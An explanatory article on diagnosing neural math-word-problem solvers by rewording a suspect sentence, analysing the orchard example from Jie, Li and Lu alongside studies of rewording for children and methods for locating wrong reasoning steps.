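# Rewording one sentence of a math word problem to find what misled a neural solver

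## Word problems, neural solvers and the idea of rewording

A math word problem is a short text that gives some quantities from which the reader has to calculate another. Schools use such problems to teach arithmetic, and computer scientists have been writing programs to solve them since the 1960s. Recent programs are mostly neural networks, which learn from large collections of solved problems instead of following handwritten rules. Such a network, called a neural solver, takes a word problem as input and produces an equation, worked steps or an answer.

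When a solver gets a problem wrong, its equation shows which calculation it chose but not which part of the text led to that choice. Rewording is one way to find out. An analyst picks the sentence that seems to have caused the error (the suspect sentence), rewrites it without changing the correct answer, and runs the solver again. If the solver now gets the problem right, the rewording is a repair, and the original wording is a candidate cause of the error. Jie, Li and Lu (2022), in *Learning to Reason Deductively*, tried this on a single problem about an orchard. Psychologists had been rewording problems for children since the 1980s, and they had some of the same difficulties interpreting the results.

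### From text to calculation

*The Effect of Contextual and Conceptual Rewording on Mathematical Problem-Solving Performance* (Haghverdi and Wiest, 2016) includes a problem roughly like this: Ardabil is 10 degrees colder than Tehran. It is 15 degrees in Tehran. Arak is 4 degrees warmer than Ardabil. What is the temperature in Arak?

The gold expression, meaning the reference calculation that gives the correct answer, is (15 − 10) + 4 = 9. The 10 comes before the 15 in the text, so a reader who took the numbers in order would start with 10 − 15. The second step uses the result of the first, Ardabil's 5 degrees, which appears nowhere in the problem. A solver has to pick out the quantities, decide which two to combine first and by which operation, and then use the result in the next step. Jie and colleagues point out that some problems also include a quantity irrelevant to the question, or need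 a constant such as π that isn't in the text.

One family of solvers writes out the whole equation. The simplest of these work like translation programs, reading the problem and producing the expression symbol by symbol. Others generate a tree, with the last operation at the top and the earlier ones on the branches below. For the temperature problem, a tree solver would choose the "+" first, then fill in 15 − 10 on one side and 4 on the other. Jie and colleagues object that this order explains little to a human learner, who would be unlikely to start with the final addition. They also object to the repetition. In one of their examples, a problem about a long division, the gold expression is ((8 × 3 + 3) × (8 × 3 + 3) ÷ 6) + 8, and a plain tree solver has to build 8 × 3 + 3 twice.

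Their own solver builds the equation one operation at a time. It starts with the list of quantities in the problem, plus any constants. At each step it considers every pair on the list under every operation and gives each combination a score, which is the sum of a score for each of the two quantities and a score for the expression they would form. It takes the best combination and adds the result to the list as a new quantity. If $Q^{(t)}$ is the list after step $t$ and $e^{(t)}$ is the expression formed at that step, then

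$$Q^{(t)} = Q^{(t-1)} \cup \{e^{(t)}\}.$$

On the temperature problem, a correct run would form 15 − 10 at the first step and add 4 to the result at the second. At each step, the solver also scores whether to stop. After each step, it updates its internal representation of every quantity to reflect the expression it has just formed; otherwise a combination that ranked high at the start would keep ranking high throughout. Because results go back on the list, the division problem needs five operations instead of seven. On MAWPS, an English collection in which 97% of the problems need only one or two operations, the best version reached 92.0% accuracy, against 88.7% for the best earlier solver in the comparison. The step-by-step form also makes errors easier to trace, because a wrong equation has a first wrong step, and the two quantities joined at that step usually appear in particular sentences.

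Language models, the third kind, are built to continue text rather than to do arithmetic. They solve a word problem by writing a continuation that ends in an answer. They usually write a chain of thought first, which consists of worked steps in ordinary language: Ardabil is at 15 − 10 = 5 degrees, so Arak is at 5 + 4 = 9. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one. Unless the model has a calculator or can run code, it also does the arithmetic itself, so it can choose the right operations and still miscalculate. An equation-writing solver cannot make this mistake because an ordinary program evaluates its equation.

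### Right answers and right equations

A correct equation, correctly evaluated, always gives the correct answer, but a wrong equation sometimes does too. Suppose Tehran is at 4 degrees, Ardabil is 2 degrees colder, and Arak is still 4 degrees warmer than Ardabil. The gold expression is (4 − 2) + 4 = 6. A solver that wrongly divides gets (4 ÷ 2) + 4 = 6. Checking only the final number would miss the mistake. With the original temperatures, the same mistake would give 5.5 and be obvious.

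Comparing equations is also difficult, because a problem can have several correct ones. The expression 15 + 4 − 10 does not match (15 − 10) + 4 symbol for symbol, but both give 9, and they would still agree if the three numbers changed. The reference equations can also be wrong. Jie and colleagues note that MathQA, a widely used collection, contains a number of equations that do not lead to the correct answer, and they kept only problems with correct ones. A fair check therefore tests whether the solver's equation is equivalent to a correct reference equation, both for the problem's numbers and for others. An analyst who checks only the answer after rewording a sentence will count a wrong equation as a repair if it happens to give the right number.

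### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

An answer-preserving rewording changes the wording of a problem but not its correct answer. In the temperature problem, replacing the first sentence with "Tehran is 10 degrees warmer than Ardabil" leaves Arak at 9 degrees. An answer-changing edit is a small edit that changes the correct answer. Replacing the first sentence with "Ardabil is 10 degrees warmer than Tehran" puts Ardabil at 25 degrees and Arak at 29.

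The first edit tests whether a solver's answer changes with a difference in wording that should not matter, and the second tests whether its answer stays at 9 when it should change. An analyst who wants to know what misled a solver needs mainly the first kind of edit, because it varies the wording while keeping the correct answer the same.

Rewording a problem can change how people calculate the answer, even when the answer stays the same. Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2020), in *Semantic congruence in arithmetic*, describe a study by Coquin-Viennot and Moreau in which a florist prepares 5 roses and 7 tulips for each of 14 candidates, and children work out the total number of flowers. They can add first, 14 × (5 + 7), or multiply first, 14 × 5 + 14 × 7, and both methods give 168. Among fifth graders, 44% added first. When the text said that each candidate got "a bouquet" made up of the same flowers,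 68% did.

Changing only the numbers can also affect how people solve a problem. Gros and colleagues report an experiment in which Thevenot and Oakhill asked adults how many more marbles one person had than two others together. When the numbers were small, participants added the two others' marbles and subtracted the sum, but with three-digit numbers they tended to subtract the two amounts one at a time, which left less to keep in mind.

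### Rewording problems for children

In *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, Cummins, Kintsch, Reusser and colleagues (1988) attributed much of children's difficulty with word problems to abstract or ambiguous language. They had children recall problems as well as solve them, and correct solutions were associated with accurate recall of the problem's structure. Many of the wrong answers were correct solutions to a problem the child had misunderstood. On that account, a wrong equation is a clue to a misreading, which a clearer sentence should prevent.

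In 1983, Hudson showed that rewording a question can greatly change how often children answer it correctly. He showed young children eight pictures, such as one of five birds and some worms, and asked two questions about them. One was how many more birds than worms there were. The other was how many birds would not get a worm if they all raced over and each tried to get one. Both questions have the same answer. According to Gros and colleagues, kindergarteners answered the first correctly 25% of the time and the second 96% of the time.

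*Children's Understanding of Quantity and Their Ability to Use Graphical Information* (Cividanes-Lago, 1993) gives 64% and 100% for the same experiment, apparently for all 64 children, aged four to eight. The two accounts conflict as reported, because the whole sample cannot have scored 100% if its kindergarteners scored 96%. The higher pair probably belongs to the oldest children, and the gap is large in both sets of figures.

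The reason for the gap is less clear. Hudson concluded that the children could work out the difference but had trouble with the phrase "how many more … than". Cividanes-Lago objected that his second question not only dropped the word "more" but also turned a static comparison into an event in which birds go after worms. Her first experiment partly separated these changes. She asked some questions of the form "how many more does A have than B?" and others about how much more B would need to have the same as A. Both contain "more", but the five- and six-year-olds did much better on the second form, so the word alone cannot explain the difficulty. She attributes it to both language and structure, arguing that small children easily understand "more" as an addition, as in "more milk", but only later understand it as a comparison between two separate amounts.

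In 1985, De Corte, Verschaffel and De Win gave first and second graders several types of standard problem, along with reworded versions that stated the relations between the quantities more explicitly. In one standard problem, Bob got 2 cookies and now has 5, and the children had to find how many he had in the beginning. The reworded version first stated that Bob had some cookies, and then that he got 2 more. In the figures that Gros and colleagues report, 36% of the children solved standard problems of this type and 55% solved the reworded ones. On comparison problems, success rose from 47% to 70% in first grade and from 76% to 90% in second grade. The cookie example is the better model for work on solvers because its rewording keeps the same story. In the comparison example, the rewording replaced Pete's and Ann's apples with riders who might not get a horse, which changed the objects,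 the story and the question all at once.

By then researchers were using "rewording" for two rather different things, which Vicente, Orrantia and Verschaffel (2007) distinguished in *Influence of situational and conceptual rewording on word problem solving*. Conceptual rewording makes the relations between the quantities explicit. Situational rewording adds detail to the story, such as who the people are, what they want, and what happens when and why. The researchers tested both with a two-step problem about Peter, who has 37 metres of cable, buys some more, uses some and ends up with 11. The conceptual version added that he joined the new cable to the old and took what he used from "the resulting total". The situational version explained that Peter was renewing the wiring in his house and realised he did not have enough cable.

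The 208 children, in grades three to five, each solved two problems in every wording. Vicente and colleagues gave credit for choosing the right operations on the right numbers and ignored arithmetic mistakes, so they were in effect scoring equations. The difficult problems asked how much cable Peter had bought, which a child can only find by working back from the end of the story.

| Wording | All problems | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
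|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 82% | 29% |
| Situational | 52% | 76% | 28% |
| Conceptual | 66% | 83% | 49% |

Conceptual rewording helped, almost entirely on the difficult problems. Third graders gained the most, with their success on those problems rising from 22% to 50%, while the fifth graders' gain was too small to be statistically significant. The situational version, which told a richer story, did not help the children overall, and it made the easy problems harder for the fourth graders. One possible reason was its length, since it was by far the longest version. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 192 other children, using shorter additions about time and cause only. Wording again made no significant difference overall.

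Haghverdi and Wiest's study in Arak appears to contradict the other study. They split 80 seventh-grade boys into four groups of 20, gave everyone the same six problems in the morning, and gave three of the groups reworded versions in the afternoon. The error score, which could run from 0 to 12, changed little in the group that saw the original problems again (5.50 to 4.95). It fell from 5.80 to 2.75 with conceptual rewording and from 5.35 to 2.25 with situational rewording, which Haghverdi and Wiest call contextual. The difference between the two was not significant. But their contextual version of the temperature problem replaces three cities with one boy's marks in three school subjects, adding no story and keeping the length about the same. Swapping an unfamiliar setting for a familiar one is a different edit from adding motives and events, so the two studies can both be right. The rewordings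 in Arak reduced wrong procedures and missing answers, which is where a misread sentence would show up, but had no significant effect on copying and calculation slips.

These results are all averages over many children, because a child who has already worked through one version of a problem brings that experience to the second. A trained solver whose internal values stay fixed carries nothing over from one run to the next, so an analyst can give it both the original and the reworded problem and compare the two equations directly. The analyst can therefore investigate a single error, whereas the psychologists could only ask which wordings are easier in general.

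## The orchard problem: the method worked through once

The problem that Jie and colleagues reworded comes from Math23k, a collection of primary-school word problems in Chinese. An orchard has 255 apple trees. "Planting another 35 pear trees" makes the number of pear trees "exactly the same as the apple trees". If every 20 pear trees form a row, how many rows are there in total? There are now 255 − 35 = 220 pear trees, which make 11 rows of 20. The gold expression is (255 − 35) ÷ 20. The solver added 35 instead of subtracting it, which gave (255 + 35) ÷ 20 = 14.5.

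The solver usually did better than this, reaching the correct value on 92.0% of Math23k problems with two operations and 85.1% of the whole test set. Its wrong equation here shows that the error was in the first operation. To trace that error to a sentence, Jie and colleagues used the scores the solver had computed for its first step.

### How the solver scores a step

The solver first replaces every number with the same marker, so 255, 35 and 20 become identical. A language model already trained on large amounts of text (the Chinese version of BERT or RoBERTa) then converts the problem into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The vector at each marker represents the quantity that was there. The vector for 35 can depend on the words in all three sentences, but not on the size of 35. If the orchard had 400 apple trees, the solver would produce the same equation with 400 in place of 255.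 Rewording suits this solver because only the text around the numbers can mislead it. The adults in Thevenot and Oakhill's experiment, by contrast, changed their method when the numbers got bigger.

For the orchard problem, the list of quantities starts with five entries: the three numbers in the text and the two constants that the solver keeps for Math23k. These form 15 pairs, including each entry paired with itself. The solver tries each pair with addition, multiplication and exponentiation, and with subtraction and division in both directions, which gives 105 candidates for the first step.

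For each candidate, the solver computes a vector for the expression that the step would create:

$$e_{i,j,op} = \mathrm{FFN}_{op}\left([\,q_i,\; q_j,\; q_i \circ q_j\,]\right)$$

Here $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the vectors of the two quantities, and $q_i \circ q_j$ is their element-by-element product. Each operation has its own small neural network, $\mathrm{FFN}_{op}$. The addition and subtraction networks therefore receive the same input for 255 and 35 but turn it into different vectors.

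The score of a candidate is a sum of four terms:

$$S = s_q(q_i) + s_q(q_j) + s_e(e_{i,j,op}) + w_\tau \cdot \mathrm{FFN}(e_{i,j,op})$$

The first two terms measure how suitable each quantity is for this step, regardless of its partner or the operation. The third measures how well the operation fits this pair. The last term scores the stop decision, whose label $\tau$ is 1 if the equation ends with this step and 0 if it continues. The solver scores every candidate with both values of $\tau$.

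In the orchard problem, the right and the wrong first step both join 255 and 35. Their first two terms are equal and cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$S(255+35) - S(255-35) = \left[s_e(e_+) - s_e(e_-)\right] + w_0 \cdot \left[\mathrm{FFN}(e_+) - \mathrm{FFN}(e_-)\right]$$

The symbols $e_+$ and $e_-$ stand for the vectors of the sum and the difference, and $w_0$ is the weight for continuing. The solver had picked the right two numbers, and its only error was in how it related them.

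The solver adds the winning candidate, 255 + 35, to the list as a sixth quantity. It then updates the vectors of the others with a gated recurrent unit, a standard component that combines each old vector with the vector of the new expression. Jie and colleagues give the example of the target (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), where a solver without this update would keep choosing 1 + 2 and never reach 3 + 4. Without the update, accuracy on Math23k fell from 85.1% to 77.8%. On MAWPS, where nearly all the problems are short, it fell only from 92.0% to 91.8%.

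At the second step, the solver had six quantities and 147 candidates. It divided the sum by 20 and stopped, which was the right second step applied to the wrong quantity. It couldn't undo the addition because it commits to the best candidate at each step. Jie and colleagues suggest that beam search, which keeps several partial equations open, could improve on this, although they expect it to be hard to design for a growing list of candidates. A pupil might notice that an orchard can't have 14.5 rows, but the solver can't, because it chooses its operations without access to the numbers.

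### The rewording and its effect

The wrong step combined 255, from the first sentence, with 35, from the second. Jie and colleagues looked for the cause in those two sentences and settled on the second. They replaced it with "The number of pear trees are 35 fewer than the apple trees" and left the rest of the problem unchanged. There are still 220 pear trees and 11 rows, so the rewording preserves the answer. They then compared the solver's scores, reported as probabilities, for the two first steps.

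| Second sentence | 255 + 35 | 255 − 35 | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.068 | 0.062 | +0.092 |
| Reworded | 0.061 | 0.067 | −0.094 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is positive when the solver ranks addition higher and negative when it ranks subtraction higher. The two calculations are

$$\ln\frac{0.068}{0.062} \approx +0.092, \qquad \ln\frac{0.061}{0.067} \approx -0.094.$$

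The rewording moved the log ratio by about 0.186. The published probabilities have only three decimals, so the true shift could be anywhere from about 0.155 to 0.217. No rounding within those limits would change the sign of either log ratio, so the reversal is real for this solver and these two texts.

The edit also reversed a near tie. Addition started out about 10% more probable than subtraction and ended up about 9% less probable, and neither probability moved by more than 0.007. Because the solver always takes the top candidate, however small its lead, any edit that lowered the log ratio by a little more than 0.092 would have put subtraction ahead. How much this shift matters depends on how far the log ratio moves when someone rewords a sentence unrelated to the error. If such edits often move it by 0.2, this repair could easily be an accident, but if they usually move it by 0.01, the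 second sentence clearly matters. Jie and colleagues give no figures for other edits.

The probabilities themselves are hard to interpret. The paper, including its appendices, doesn't explain how Jie and colleagues calculated them from the scores. The usual way is a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total over all candidates. If they used one, the total cancels in a ratio and the log ratio is the difference between the two scores, which is a good reason to use the log ratio instead of the probabilities. The 105 candidates would each have a probability of about 0.0095 if all their scores were equal, so 0.068 would be roughly seven times the even share. On the same assumption, the two steps in the table account for only 13% of the probability, and the paper doesn't report how the other 87% is divided among the remaining candidates.

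Nor did the training give the solver any reason to produce meaningful probabilities. At each step, the quantity it minimised was

$$\max_{\text{all candidates}} S \;-\; S(\text{gold step}),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. This is a margin-type loss, in that it compares the gold step with its best rival, but it doesn't require any particular margin. Once the gold step has the highest score, the difference is zero, and the training doesn't push the two further apart. Narrow leads may therefore be common in this solver even when it is right, and a probability of 0.068 doesn't mean that the solver would be right 6.8% of the time.

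The scale of the scores is also partly arbitrary. Doubling the final weights in all four terms would double every log ratio in the table without changing any equation. A log ratio of 0.092 is therefore small or large only in comparison with others from the same trained solver.

Running the solver again would not settle the matter. It makes no random choices after training, so it has none of the sampling noise that affects language models, and the same text gives the same scores. Retraining it could change them. For their accuracy figures, Jie and colleagues trained the solver with five random seeds, which set its starting weights, and averaged the results. The average accuracy on Math23k was stable, with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, but the five solvers could still differ on individual problems. The orchard example gives scores from only one of them, and with a lead this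 narrow, one of the other four might well have chosen subtraction from the start.

### From the scores to a reading difficulty

Jie and colleagues observed the wrong equation, the probabilities of two candidate steps before and after the edit, and the change from addition to subtraction at the first step. They don't print the complete equation for the reworded problem. If we call the result a repair, we assume that the solver then divided by 20 and stopped, as it had before. That seems likely, since the third sentence didn't change.

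They "believe" the meaning of the second sentence may have been hard for the solver to process, and they describe the new sentence as semantically more straightforward. They conclude from the reversal that their solver is highly interpretable and that solving word problems is closely connected with reading comprehension.

This explanation has some merit. The original sentence describes an event that increases the number of pear trees, but the calculation has to undo that increase. The new sentence gives the relation directly, without describing an event, which makes it what Vicente and colleagues call a conceptual rewording. The children in their study gained most from such rewordings on problems where they had to work back from the end of the story, as the reader here has to work back from 255. A child who added 35 because the story is about planting more trees would make the same mistake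 as the solver.

But the edit changed several things at once. It removed the planting and the word "another", added "fewer", a cue word for subtraction, and made the number of pear trees the subject of the sentence. A solver that had only learned to add after "another" and subtract after "fewer" would show the same reversal without understanding the situation any better. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need more rewordings that each change one feature.

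Tracing the wrong operation to the second sentence is also less certain than it looks. The positions of 255 and 35 show where the numbers came from, but the language model computes their vectors from the whole text. The third sentence could have contributed to the addition, for instance through the words "in total". The successful rewording of the second sentence is evidence that it matters, but changing the third might have worked as well.

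A control rewording would have helped with this. It would change about as much of the text but should leave the error in place if the difficulty is in the meaning of the second sentence. Jie and colleagues report no such control, and the paper has only one rewording of one problem. They don't say how they chose the example or whether they tried others. If they looked through several errors for one that a rewording would fix, the example is still genuine, but it doesn't show how often the method works.

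Math23k is in Chinese, and the solver processed Chinese text, but the paper prints both versions of the problem only in English. Words like "another" and "fewer" come from the translation. The Chinese sentences may express the same relations with different words, or differ from each other more or less than the English ones do. Any claim about a particular cue word would have to be based on the Chinese text.

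### Was the original problem ambiguous?

The planting in the second sentence could be hypothetical or real. If it is hypothetical, the orchard has 220 pear trees and 11 rows, as the gold expression assumes. But someone might also take the extra 35 trees as planted and work out the rows for all 255 pear trees "in total". The calculation would then be 255 ÷ 20 = 12.75, or 12 full rows with 15 trees left over.

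Most readers would probably choose the first interpretation, partly because it gives a whole number of rows. The solver can't use this clue because identical markers replace the numbers in its input, hiding the fact that 220 is divisible by 20 and 255 is not. The original problem is therefore more ambiguous for the solver than for a person who can see the numbers.

The new sentence removes the ambiguity because it doesn't mention planting and leaves only 220 trees to arrange. So the edit may have fixed a faulty problem, and the change in the solver's equation may be little evidence of a weakness in the solver. The edit preserves the answer only if the original problem had a single correct answer.

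The solver's equation is wrong under both interpretations, since neither gives 290 pear trees. A solver that treated the planting as real should have divided 255 by 20 and left 35 out, but this one added 35 to a number that already included it. The ambiguity does, however, put the explanation for the improvement in doubt.

The published probabilities fit a change in how the solver related the two numbers slightly better than they fit the removal of a competing interpretation. If the second interpretation had been drawing the solver towards 255 ÷ 20, the clearer sentence should have moved probability away from that step, and some of it should have gone to 255 − 35. But the combined probability of the addition and subtraction steps in the table was 0.130 before the edit and 0.128 after it, so subtraction gained about as much as addition lost. This is weak evidence, because probability could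 also have shifted among the other 103 candidates. The solver was also poor at leaving numbers out. Its accuracy on Math23k was 87.1% when the gold expression used every quantity in the text and 62.1% when it didn't, so it might have given 255 ÷ 20 a low score even if that step had clearly been correct under the text's wording.

Faulty problems are common enough to make this a practical concern. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen collections of test questions. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 of the 300 problems sampled from GSM8K, a collection of English grade-school word problems, because the text was contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They also removed 27 of the 300 from SVAMP. These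 are minimum figures, because an ambiguous problem would have gone uninspected if every model read it the way its answer key assumed.

An analyst who starts from an error is more likely to run into such a problem than one who picks problems at random. In most of the fifteen collections, faulty questions and wrong answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. That proportion would probably be lower for the solver of Jie and colleagues. Vendrow and colleagues tested some of the best models of January 2025, when such models scored about 95% on GSM8K and made few real mistakes. The 2022 solver missed 15% of the Math23k test problems, and many of those misses must have been real mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues didn't examine Math23k, so its share of faulty problems is unknown.

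Comparing many solvers on the original wording would give some indication of whether the orchard problem itself is flawed. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, expect models with high overall scores to do better on each individual question too. When they don't, the question may be flawed, and a person should check it. In the best case, 84% of the questions this method flagged had evident flaws. If strong solvers got the orchard problem wrong as often as weak ones, and particularly if they answered 12 or 12.75, the ambiguity would be the more likely explanation. If nearly all of them answered 11, the fault would more plausibly lie with the solver that answered 14.5.

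On their code page, *Deductive Reasoning for Math Word Problem Solving*, Jie, Li and Lu (2022) offer copies of the solver already trained on Math23k. With one of these and the Chinese text, anyone could get some of the missing evidence by running a control rewording and looking up the score for 255 ÷ 20 before and after the edit.

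## Choosing which sentence to reword

Jie and colleagues found the suspect sentence by tracing the numbers in the solver's first wrong step back to the text. This method works only if the solver shows its steps. Otherwise, an analyst can compare the wrong equation with the gold expression, delete sentences one at a time, or reword each sentence in turn and see which edit has the largest effect.

A short problem from *Practice Makes a Solver Perfect* (Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2022) is enough to try these out. It reads roughly as follows. Audrey needs 6 cartons of berries for a cobbler. She already has 2 cartons of strawberries and 3 of blueberries. How many more cartons should she buy? The gold expression is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1. The solver gave 6 − 2 + 3 = 7, which is more cartons than the whole recipe needs.

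### Tracing a wrong step to its sentence

The wrong equation, read from left to right, subtracts 2 from 6 and then adds 3. The subtraction is correct, because the strawberries reduce what Audrey has to buy to 4 cartons. The error is in the next step, which adds 3 to that 4. The 3 comes from the second sentence. The 4 is a result, so the analyst traces it back to the 6 in the first sentence and the 2 in the second. Since the solver mishandled the 3, the second sentence is the most likely to have misled it.

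A step is wrong only if no correct solution could include it. Instead of computing 6 − 2 − 3, a solver could start with 2 + 3 = 5, the number of berries Audrey has, and subtract that from 6. An analyst who checked this only against 6 − 2 − 3 would mark a correct addition as the first error.

Tracing can also miss the misleading sentence, because it can only lead to sentences that contain numbers. Audrey's question contains none, but the whole calculation depends on it, and it includes "more", a cue word for addition. If that word misled the solver, an analyst who relied on tracing would reword the wrong sentence.

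### When there is only an equation

Kumar and colleagues' solver didn't show any steps. The equation apparently came from the simplest of the three solvers they tested, which writes its output symbol by symbol, so "first 6 − 2, then + 3" is the order of the arithmetic and may not match the order of anything inside the solver. The analyst can compare the equation with the gold expression and list the differences. If an operation is wrong, the sentence to reword is the one with the numbers it joins, and if a number is missing, it is the one that gives that number.

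Sometimes this points to more than one sentence. In another of their examples, Ricardo puts 5 cookies in each bag and has 7 chocolate chip and 3 oatmeal cookies. The number of bags is (7 + 3) ÷ 5, but the solver gave (7 ÷ 3) ÷ 3. The missing 5 is in the first sentence, and the wrongly divided 7 and 3 are in the second. The two equations don't show which sentence to reword first.

In the berry problem, the solver's error may have been in writing the equation rather than in reading any particular sentence. Its original output, as Kumar and colleagues print it, was 6 − (2) + 3. After they retrained it on a larger set of problems, it gave the correct equation, 6 − (2 + 3). The two have the same numbers and operations in the same order and differ only in where the bracket closes, so the solver may have had the right structure the first time and closed the bracket one number too early. A solver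 that builds the equation as a tree can't make this mistake, because it doesn't write brackets.

### Tracing through a chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought seems easier to trace, since the steps are in words. Suppose a model working on the three-cities problem writes that Ardabil is at 15 + 10 = 25 degrees, so Arak is at 29. The first step is wrong, and the second follows correctly from it. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call the first a native error and the second an accumulation error. They had language models link each step to the earlier steps it depends on, then check it against those steps alone. On GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94% of the links, and checking steps this way made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate. The links only connect steps to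 each other, so the analyst still has to connect the faulty step to a sentence of the problem.

The step that looks wrong may also come later than the mistake. A model might write that Audrey has 2 cartons, which is true of the strawberries, and conclude that she should buy 6 − 2 = 4. The error becomes visible in the conclusion, but the model had already left out the blueberries. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, therefore check both whether each step follows from what came before and whether it properly supports what comes next.

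More basically, the written steps may not be what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites experiments in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%, although their explanations never mentioned the order. A sentence in a word problem could likewise influence a model without being mentioned in its steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that steps that are consistent with each other could equally be an explanation after the fact.

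Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much the written steps matter by corrupting them. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model, had answered correctly, changed one step of each solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. On GSM8K, where they changed a number or an operation, 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, and 94.5% reached the right answer without mentioning the error. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 40.9% ended in a wrong answer. The type of edit doesn't explain the gap, since numerical changes to BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic problems led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time.

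For easy word problems, then, a written step is poor evidence of what determined the answer, because the model can reread the problem and recalculate. But an analyst looking for a suspect sentence starts from a wrong answer, and most wrong answers come on problems that are hard for the model, where Jia and Mu found that the steps mattered more. Tracing is therefore probably more reliable for real errors than the 3.9% suggests. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they planted every error in a correct solution.

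How much an error misleads a solver also depends on the model. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of GSM8K solutions, with and without a planted arithmetic error, and had them finish the solutions. On 100 problems, the error reduced the accuracy of Ministral 3B, one of the smallest models, from 80% to 22%. GPT 5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's didn't fall.

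If the analyst can run the model many times, there is a more direct way to find the step that mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, have the model finish its solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. If $V$ is the share of runs from before the step that reach the original answer, and $Q$ is the share from after it, the effect of the step is

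$$A = Q - V.$$

When the original answer is wrong, a large positive $A$ marks a step that made that wrong answer more likely. $A$ can differ greatly between steps that look alike. In one geometry solution, two sentences began by mentioning a possible mistake. One had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Language models that judged the steps only by reading them were much less accurate, although a model trained for the task did fairly well on wrong answers. In the wrong solutions of a small Qwen3 model, the step that most often had a large effect was the one stating the final answer. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model often made up a wrong answer at the end when it wasn't using its longer "thinking" mode. When that happens, there is no earlier step to trace, so the analyst has to find the sentence to reword some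 other way.

### Having a model find the first wrong step

Checking solutions by hand is slow, so a language model that could point out the first wrong step would be useful. Published success rates for this task range from under 5% to over 90%, largely because they measure different things.

In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested three open models on worked solutions to linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, not on word problems. Each model had to give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none, and only an exact match counted. The models scored 86% to 98% on solutions that followed the usual route, but 14% to 24% on altered solutions, which included valid but unusual steps such as doubling both sides.

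Excluding the third of altered solutions that contained no error barely changes the range, which becomes 13% to 24%. The models rejected 76% to 85% of these correct solutions, so they often seem to have mistaken the unusual step for an error. Further training brought the best model up to 94%. The low scores are therefore a reason for caution with unfamiliar solution routes, but a poor estimate of how often a model would find the error in an ordinary solution to a word problem.

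The scores were lower still in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), by Zhang, Fu and Jin. They used solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people marked the earliest wrong step. On flawed solutions, GPT-4 and GPT-5 gave the right step number 4.7% to 10.0% of the time, even though they solved 95% and 97% of the GSM8K problems themselves.

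Some of a model's mistakes in locating the wrong step may come from miscounting. ProcessBench numbers the steps from 0, so a model that counted from 1 would always be off by one. In an example about the tangent of 315°, the marked step was number 2 and GPT-4 answered 3, but its explanation described exactly the mistake people had marked. In another example, it named a real but later error, so miscounting doesn't explain every mistake. An analyst can avoid the numbering problem by asking the model to copy out the wrong step, which also makes it easier to trace the error to a sentence in the problem.

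*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a newer model. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics and logic problems, and people who checked 180 of these solutions agreed with it on 93.9%. Wen and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't need a judge like GPT-5.6, for models whose internal values are accessible. They make tiny changes to the vectors that represent the words and flag the sentences whose word probabilities are most sensitive to these changes. In wrong solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, the most sensitive 10% of sentences included the first wrong step 31% to 45% of the time, compared with 16% to 21% when they flagged the sentences with the least probable words.

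It is therefore reasonable to use a strong current model for a first check of ordinary solutions, provided that someone reviews a sample of its judgements. The model can find a faulty step, but this does not show that the step determined the answer.

### Deleting sentences

In deletion, the analyst removes a sentence, runs the solver again and sees whether the equation changes. This works even if the analyst can't see the solver's steps or scores. Several studies have deleted text from word problems, mainly to find out how much of it solvers use.

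In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021), Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal trained three solvers (Seq2Seq, GTS and Graph2Tree) on complete problems and then removed the question from every test problem. The solvers could still usually produce the expected equation. Graph2Tree's accuracy fell only from 88.7% to 77.7% on MAWPS, and from 82.2% to 64.4% on ASDiv-A, a collection of 1,218 English problems mostly for the first four grades.

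Kumar and colleagues tested the same three types of solver with four kinds of distortion. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each solver still produced the expected answer.

| Test problems | MAWPS: Seq2Seq | MAWPS: GTS | MAWPS: Graph2Tree | ASDiv-A: Seq2Seq | ASDiv-A: GTS | ASDiv-A: Graph2Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.6 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 70.6 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
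| Random words deleted | 80.2 | 81.5 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| Question dropped | 77.4 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| Sentences shuffled | 77.0 | 60.4 | 66.4 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 60.7 |
| Words shuffled | 54.9 | 34.8 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 32.3 | 34.6 |

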